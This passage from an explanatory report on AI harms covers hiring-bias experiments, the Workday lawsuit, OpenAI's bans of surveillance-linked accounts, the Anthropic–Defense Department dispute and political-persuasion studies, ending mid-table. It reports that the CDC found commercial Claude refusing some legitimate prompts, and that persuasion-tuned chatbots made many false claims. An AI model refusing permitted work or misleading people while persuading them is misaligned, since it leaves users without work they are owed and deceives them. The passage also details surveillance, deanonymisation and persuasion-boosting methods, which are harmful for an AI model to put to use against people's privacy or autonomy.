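Wilson and colleagues tested what people do with biased recommendations. They recruited 528 Americans online and gave them a series of hiring tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had similarly good résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could exclude tasks in which participants were not paying attention. All the candidates were men.

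In most tasks, participants also saw recommendations supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had set them in advance to favour one group or neither. Since participants had to choose three of the four good candidates, they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that participants chose both white candidates, based on 1,526 completed tasks.

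| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

The "mostly white" recommendations are the most realistic, because the researchers took their proportions from the same kind of ranking models as in the 2024 audit. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and the participants who saw them favoured white candidates at nearly the same rate, 75%.

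Doubting the system did not reliably protect people from its bias. For high-status jobs, even participants who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones than when they saw no recommendations.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience. However, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may accept its advice by default.

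A more serious limitation is that the four good candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. People might overrule a system that rejected an obviously better applicant. But close decisions are common in hiring, and reviewers are least likely to notice bias in them. A single shortlist of two white candidates and one Black candidate looks reasonable. As with pictures of nurses, the bias is visible only across many decisions, and a reviewer usually sees one at a time.

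### How people learn a model's bias

People may also carry a model's bias into judgements they make without its help. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this using a task with a right answer. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

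The experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small bias.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did it with the network, giving their own answer to each set before they saw the network's. Their own answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

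The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose the faces gave no clue and people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network that randomly answered "more sad" 53% of the time would match a person's answer 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). A network that always answered "more sad" would match 53% of the time. Training rewards matching, so it pushes the network towards the more common answer.

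Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on other labels. The network reproduced a 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct, but it answered "more sad" every time when the labels were random with the same bias. Hiring decisions are also inconsistent, since two recruiters often disagree about the same applicant. A model trained on past decisions could therefore exaggerate a small preference in the same way.

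The researchers also ran a version with people in place of the network. These people learned from the first group's answers and did not significantly exaggerate the bias. The participants who then worked with their answers did not become more biased. Part of the difference came from whether participants thought the source was a network or a person. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when the researchers told them the network was a person.

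The network in this experiment was an image classifier, not a language model. The researchers also did not train a new network on the third group's answers, so the experiment shows one turn of a feedback loop but not how much the bias would grow over several.

Glickman and Sharot found a smaller effect with a real image generator. They asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing any of these pictures, and 38% of the time after repeatedly seeing three of them for a second and a half at a time. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. Nobody yet knows how long such effects last.

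Ordinary image search may have a similar influence. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to find pictures of people in various occupations on Google or, in a control group, pictures of unrelated things. People who picked a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than people who picked a picture of a man did. Some of this difference came from existing beliefs, since people who already thought of an occupation as female also guessed younger ages, but the gap was larger among those who had searched for the occupation.

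### Could an unbiased model make people less biased?

If people copy a model so closely, a fair model might make them fairer. Wilson told HR Dive that employers could reduce bias by using better models. Her results support this for the decisions themselves, because participants followed recommendations in either direction.

There is less evidence that a fair model would change people's own judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error on their own fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced participants about equally, although participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

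So accurate advice can improve human judgement, but this experiment could not show that it removes a bias, because the participants had no systematic bias at the start. Equal recommendations could not show this in the hiring experiment either, because participants there treated the groups about equally without AI. A better test would start with people who favour one group. Researchers would also have to define a fair recommendation, which is harder when people are judging job applicants than when they are judging dots.

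The best field evidence in favour of automation is a 2022 study by Pisanelli, cited in *Computer says 'no'* (2023). Automated screening reduced the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with human recruiters. Because the software replaced the recruiters in that comparison, the result supports using a good model but does not show that people learn fairness from one.

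Human review is therefore a weak safeguard against bias if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first. Asking reviewers to decide before they see it should help, but the face experiment suggests this is not enough. Participants there always answered first, and their answers still became more biased over time. Reviewers can still be useful in other ways, such as catching invented qualifications or hearing an applicant's complaint.

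### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US lawsuit on automated hiring concerns software that matches and ranks applicants, not a chatbot. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue: Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about generative AI, but it may settle whether a company that sells hiring software is liable for discrimination.

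In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday. Mobley, the plaintiff, only had to meet a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Two months later, Lin refused to exclude people whose applications went through HiredScore, a screening product Workday acquired in 2024. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants from other states, according to The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*.

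More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these classes could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026 the company opposed them and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

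Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. The Washington experiment gives reason to think that software can influence a decision even when a person makes it, but it cannot show that Workday's features were biased or that recruiters followed them.

The company also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. According to its filings, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in one of these two ways, so the comparison is weak evidence without the rejection rates for each group of employers.

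### Hiding names, audits and adverse-impact tests

Hiding names is the simplest remedy, and it removes the cue that most audits vary. It may help most with short résumés. In the 2024 audit, biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when résumés contained only a name and a job title, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. An employer has to hide every applicant's name, though. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored the named ones lower and others scored them higher.

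Even without a name, a résumé can suggest an applicant's age through graduation dates and reveal their race through membership of a Black student association, a cue Wilson and colleagues used in their experiment. Hiding names from the employer also comes too late if an applicant gave ChatGPT a name and received a résumé with less experience.

Audits with paired résumés can show whether changing only the name changes the result. Auditors can run them cheaply on a model before it affects any real applicant. But the audits cover only the cues, jobs and prompts that the auditor picks, and the results may not hold for the next version of the model. They also leave out the recruiter, unless the auditor tests people and software together.

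New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. The New York law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with its enforcement, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, which gives them a reason to test a tool even if no law requires an audit.

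An adverse-impact test looks at real applicants and compares the rates at which different groups succeed:

impact ratio = selection rate of the less successful group / selection rate of the more successful group

In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, about 6.5% of the résumés with Black names and 9.7% of those with white names received a callback, a ratio of 0.67. If a model advanced 50% of white applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.96. The model would easily pass, even though this gap is about as large as the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a big employer, a two-point gap could affect thousands of people.

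A low ratio does not prove discrimination either, because the groups may differ in experience or qualifications, and in a small company the ratio may be due to chance. But an adverse-impact test can cover the whole hiring process. An employer can calculate one ratio for the model's recommendations and another for the recruiters' final choices to see whether human review reduced the gap or passed it on. Employers need adverse-impact tests to measure the outcome and paired audits to isolate the cause.

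Adverse-impact tests also require demographic data on applicants, which employers might not collect. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records the company handed over do not include applicants' ages.

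## Surveillance: accounts banned by OpenAI and the dispute over US government use

Unlike a hiring tool, which does harm when its output is skewed, a surveillance tool usually does more harm when its output is accurate, because its user wants to know who said what. Evidence is scarce because people who use language models to watch others rarely publish their results. Two of the better sources are OpenAI's descriptions of accounts it has banned and the court papers from a dispute over what the US military may do with a model it pays for.

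### The accounts OpenAI banned

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, which it nicknamed "Peer Review". According to OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), the accounts probably came from China. Their users wrote in Chinese, were active during business hours in mainland China and seemed to type their prompts by hand.

Much of their work consisted of sales descriptions for a product called "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these descriptions, the product searched posts and comments on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests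 in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company had not uncovered an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind before (Weilage, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*).

As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT did none of the monitoring. It wrote and corrected sales text and looked up public information about politicians and think tanks. It also translated screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, which comes closer to surveillance. One user had it debug code that appeared to run the monitoring tool, but the code mostly referred to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the model for analysing posts. The same user asked for help with what looked like an end-of-year performance review, which suggests that the work was part of a job.

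OpenAI does not know whether anyone ran the code, and it could not verify the sales text. Sellers have reason to exaggerate what their product does, so the claims about embassies and agents are weak evidence that a working system existed.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), from October of that year, describes more banned users who appeared to have links to the Chinese government or to be working for it:

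| What the user was trying to do | What the user asked ChatGPT for | What OpenAI knows about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content | Promotional material and project plans | ChatGPT did no scanning, and government use is unconfirmed |
| Compare transport bookings with police records, to give early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs | A general proposal | The user did not ask for help building it, and government use is unconfirmed |
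| Find out who paid for an X account that criticised the Chinese government | The funding sources | ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not include them |
| Find out who organised a petition in Mongolia | The organisers | ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not include their identities |

In the first two cases, the model did office work that a junior consultant could have done. The other two were failed attempts to surveil particular people. OpenAI's account suggests they failed because ChatGPT had no access to the private details, and it does not say that the model refused.

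A case from June 2025 is closer to traditional spying. According to OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025), users posed as staff of a news outlet and a consultancy, among others, and had ChatGPT translate their messages from Chinese into English. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy, and others offered money for classified documents. The translation was part of the intelligence collection, although OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether the approaches worked. The same group also posted propaganda. An account linked to Chinese law enforcement that OpenAI described in February 2026 is mainly a case of manipulation.

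OpenAI says the activity in the October cases looked like "individual users using ChatGPT, rather than large-scale, institutional adoption", and calls its evidence a limited snapshot. It also chose which bans to publish and presents them as support for its policy of promoting "democratic AI". The cases therefore show that some people tried to use a chatbot in this way, but not how many did or how much it helped them. They also reveal little about what Chinese agencies do with other models, since an agency with a large monitoring programme would have good reason to keep it off an American company's servers.

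### What language models change about surveillance

Computers have been able to collect and store huge amounts of text for decades, but people still had to read it. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each post would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to read a million posts. An agency could search for keywords instead, but a search for "protest" might return complaints about parking fines and miss "see you all in the square on Sunday".

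A language model can sort the posts by meaning. The agency describes what it is looking for, and the model applies that description to each post, in any language. It can also translate the relevant posts, condense thousands of them into a page for an official, and link posts from different places that seem to concern the same person or event. The product in the "Peer Review" sales text would have needed all of these abilities, since it was supposed to turn posts from foreign platforms into reports for Chinese officials.

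States used to have to pick their targets first and then read what those people wrote, because analysts were expensive. If reading costs almost nothing, an agency can read everything and choose its targets afterwards. Existing law would also protect people less. A rule that lets officials read any public post is fairly harmless when they only have time for a few hundred, but much less so when they can read every post and keep a file on everyone who writes one.

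### Inferring traits and identities from text

Language models can also infer personal details that people didn't mean to reveal. In 2023 Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, sex, income and place of residence. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. In one of their examples, a commuter who never names their city complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers have to make in central Melbourne.

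The researchers took the correct answers from people who had studied the same profiles, not from the Reddit users themselves, so the 85% measures how often the model agreed with a careful human reader. That level of agreement still matters because they estimated that the model worked about 240 times faster than a person, at about a hundredth of the cost.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went beyond inferring traits such as age, sex and city, and tried to put names to anonymous accounts. They gave an AI agent with internet access user profiles from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI system interviewed people about their work. The agent identified people "at high precision", matching what would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

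Earlier research had shown that people can be easy to identify in data without names. The best-known example used film ratings that Netflix had released for a competition. Those methods needed structured data, such as a table of films, scores and dates, whereas Lermen and colleagues worked with ordinary writing from any platform. They conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects anonymous users.

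Precision is the share of the agent's identifications that are correct, not the share of people it can identify. If an agent looks at 100 accounts, names the owners of 20 and gets 18 right, its precision is 90%, but 82 owners remain unidentified. The researchers also need to know for certain who owns the accounts they test, and those owners may be less careful about hiding than a dissident would be. So the study is good evidence that many ordinary users can no longer count on a pseudonym, but weaker evidence about people who work hard to stay anonymous.

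High accuracy can also mislead when an agency searches a whole population for a small group. Let p be the group's share of the population, s the share of its members that the system flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really belong to the group is then:

(p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a banned organisation, and a model correctly classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members. In a city of a million people, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 members and 49,950 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be members. An agency could still use the list to decide whom to investigate next, but an official with a strong automation bias might treat everyone on it as a suspect. Invented details also become a larger problem at scale. A model that adds a false affiliation to one summary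 in 100 causes little trouble when used on one suspect's file, but it would introduce 10,000 errors across a million files.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

OpenAI could ban the users it found, but a developer has a harder decision when the customer is an elected government that promises to stay within the law. In 2026 this decision led to a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

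US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

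That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company's products from sensitive military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

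Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He made it formal on 3 March under two separate laws. Anthropic had to challenge each of them in a different court, and the two courts have reached different results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
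|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | March 2026: blocked the measures for the time being | April 2026: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
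| Next step | Government appeal likely | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The California judge, Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, found that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum that relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The government later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had been ready to declare the company essential to national security days before he labelled it a threat.

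In its April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit instead attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority again found in September that the reason was the contract term, not Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

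The September ruling depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the whole list concerns people with hostile intentions. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control of any kind, so the risk could arise from "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it shapes how each new version behaves through training, and the majority thought the department could not be expected to keep using old versions for ever.

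Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the department dislikes becomes a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court and shares this worry. Henderson's reading seems to fit the neighbouring words better, since stating the terms of sale in advance is not sabotage. But the 2018 law leaves out the word "adversary", and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

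On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Unless it does, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force whatever happens in California. The department has been moving away from Claude anyway. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, a government lawyer said the department intended to finish by 30 September. Lin's ruling does not require it to resume using Claude.

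### Who may define misuse?

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. In her March order, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that this was a public policy question and not hers to answer. Both sides accept that the department may stop using Claude and buy from someone else, but they disagree about what a company may demand while it remains a supplier.

The case for the government rests on accountability. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that it can't become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance, and courts and Congress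 can impose limits, whereas Anthropic is unelected.

The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic denies ever seeking a say in operations, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop one. Still, a commander could reasonably want to know before an operation starts whether the software will be available.

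Anthropic made two different arguments about surveillance. The first is that Claude might malfunction and gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and that Anthropic knows better than a customer how its models fail. This argument has some merit because errors add up across a population. But the department could run its own tests, and the argument would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

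The second argument concerns misuse, and it gets stronger as models improve. Amodei wrote to the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, "all lawful uses" is a weak promise, because it allows any use that legislators didn't foresee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company repeated the point in its October petition.

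The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he is right, the prohibition would have barely restricted the department, and its real objection was to letting a supplier write the rule. But the two sides may define "mass surveillance" differently. An agency's analysis of millions of public posts, for example, might be legal and still count as mass surveillance in Anthropic's sense.

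If only one company can provide a capable model, its terms work almost like a law that nobody voted for, but if several can, a company's refusal mostly limits only itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. This makes it hard to see the two prohibitions as a veto over the military. It also means that they could do little to prevent the surveillance Anthropic was worried about unless other developers insisted on similar terms.

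The government's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, which everyone agrees it may do, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat. Anthropic's second argument is persuasive about the gap in the law, but that does not make a company's sales terms a good way to fill it. Those terms can change with the company's management or finances, and the people under surveillance have no say in them.

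The dispute also illustrates the earlier point that what counts as a failure depends on which functions someone lists at the start. Anthropic considered refusing to help with mass surveillance one of Claude's intended functions, but the department considered a tool defective if it came with any limit beyond the law, and testing the model could not show which of them was right.

### Bans, contract terms and law

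OpenAI could find the "Peer Review" users because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, where the company can examine what people type. Account monitoring has produced some of the little public evidence of such misuse, and a ban at least forces people to start again. But by the time OpenAI banned the users, they already had their sales text and corrected code. Some banned users move to another provider. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company sells deepfake-detection software, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI's cases show people "hopping between models when they get banned". He has a product to sell, but the user who debugged the "Peer Review" code did refer to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the one from Meta.

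Monitoring carries its own privacy risk, because a company that searches its users' conversations for signs of surveillance is itself analysing what millions of people write. Those conversations are often more private than anything the users would post publicly, and a government could demand the results of the analysis.

Contract terms have the opposite weakness. The version of Claude for government users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. Lin's order describes the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that the company has no technical means of enforcing. If the department had broken the policy on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or an admission. The policy could still have had some effect, since it tells officials who want to follow the rules what those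 rules are and gives a worried employee a written prohibition to cite.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse such requests. This needs no access to the customer's prompts, but it is imprecise, because a police state and a researcher who studies police states can make the same request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts it needed for its work. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange suitable access. The D.C. Circuit's majority had trained-in refusals in mind when it treated Anthropic's influence over new versions of the model as a risk. If the ruling stands, developers who want military contracts have a strong reason not to try either method.

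Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken all of these remedies. The "Peer Review" code used one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Meta would not see the prompts, has no account to close, and can't recall the copies. According to Weilage, the company told Bloomberg that, if its model was involved, it was only one of many available, "including AI models made in China". That is a fair point, but it applies equally to every other open-weight model, so withdrawing any one of them would not fix the problem. Llama 3.1 8B is also small enough to run on a good home computer, and sorting posts by topic does not require a leading model.

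The "Peer Review" users still used ChatGPT for debugging and sales text, presumably because it was better at those tasks, which is how OpenAI found out about the tool. As open-weight models improve, people like them will have less reason to expose themselves this way.

Law is the one remedy that does not depend on which model people use. A ban on compiling files about people's politics applies whether an agency uses Claude, a downloaded model or human clerks. The EU has taken this approach to some biometric practices by prohibiting the use itself. Law can also restrict access to data, since even the best model can't link travel bookings to police records if the agency has no right to the bookings.

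But a law against state surveillance works only where courts can enforce it against the state. In the cases from China, the government appeared to be the customer, and no Chinese court is likely to stop it from reading what Uyghurs abroad post online. Other measures might protect them. For example, social media platforms can make it harder to collect posts in bulk. US courts can enforce such a law, but Congress would first have to decide which kinds of large-scale analysis to forbid.

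## Manipulation: persuasion experiments and influence operations

People who use AI to watch a government's critics may also use it to attack them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to write comments harassing dissidents and to plan a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media.

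Evidence about manipulation with AI comes mainly from experiments and from reports on covert campaigns, and the two seem to conflict. In the experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes often shifted people's political opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But most posts in the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed reached almost nobody.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

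*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. They could leave with their payment after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

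The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation:

effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

If the two averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 points. Across all the chatbot versions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
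|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, the small open-weight model also found in the "Peer Review" surveillance code, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training for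 persuasion was 51%.

Developers' ordinary post-training can affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest then available would gain only 3.2 points. That estimate is uncertain because size made no reliable difference among the commercial models, which companies train in different and mostly secret ways.

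The prompt that asked for facts and evidence had the largest effect of the eight, 10.6 points, which was 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

Personalisation added little, even when the model had a participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their opinion. This is good evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring arguments to individuals. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage in the United States for tailored messages, or for interactive ones. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more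 persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The two teams used different issues and designs, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how the conversation is set up.

### Why the persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of the claims, its ratings were similar to those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

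But most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. With the prompt for facts and evidence, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also about 13 points less accurate than the one from August 2024. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the chatbots made about 22 factual claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

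The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The number of claims mattered more. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

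This probably happens because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of well-learned ones and generates plausible substitutes, much as the models in Naboulsi's experiment invented references when asked for citations. If so, many of the false claims are hallucinations, and the goal of persuading makes them more common. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may be avoidable, since further training on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

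### Conversations about real elections

In a related paper in Nature, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers instructed the model to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

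*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two papers, reports that the conversations raised support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters did. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opponents in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points before their 2025 elections. The effect was above 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions about it.

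Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That figure is only roughly comparable to a shift in support on a 100-point scale. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will probably still vote for Trump, so an average shift of 3 points does not mean that 3% of voters changed sides.

In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing ones, even though both were instructed to be factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. A campaign could therefore unintentionally mislead voters by using a model with less knowledge of its side of the argument.

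### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. Both argued for policy positions in typed conversations with people in the UK. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The control group had a neutral chat with a chatbot.

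| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
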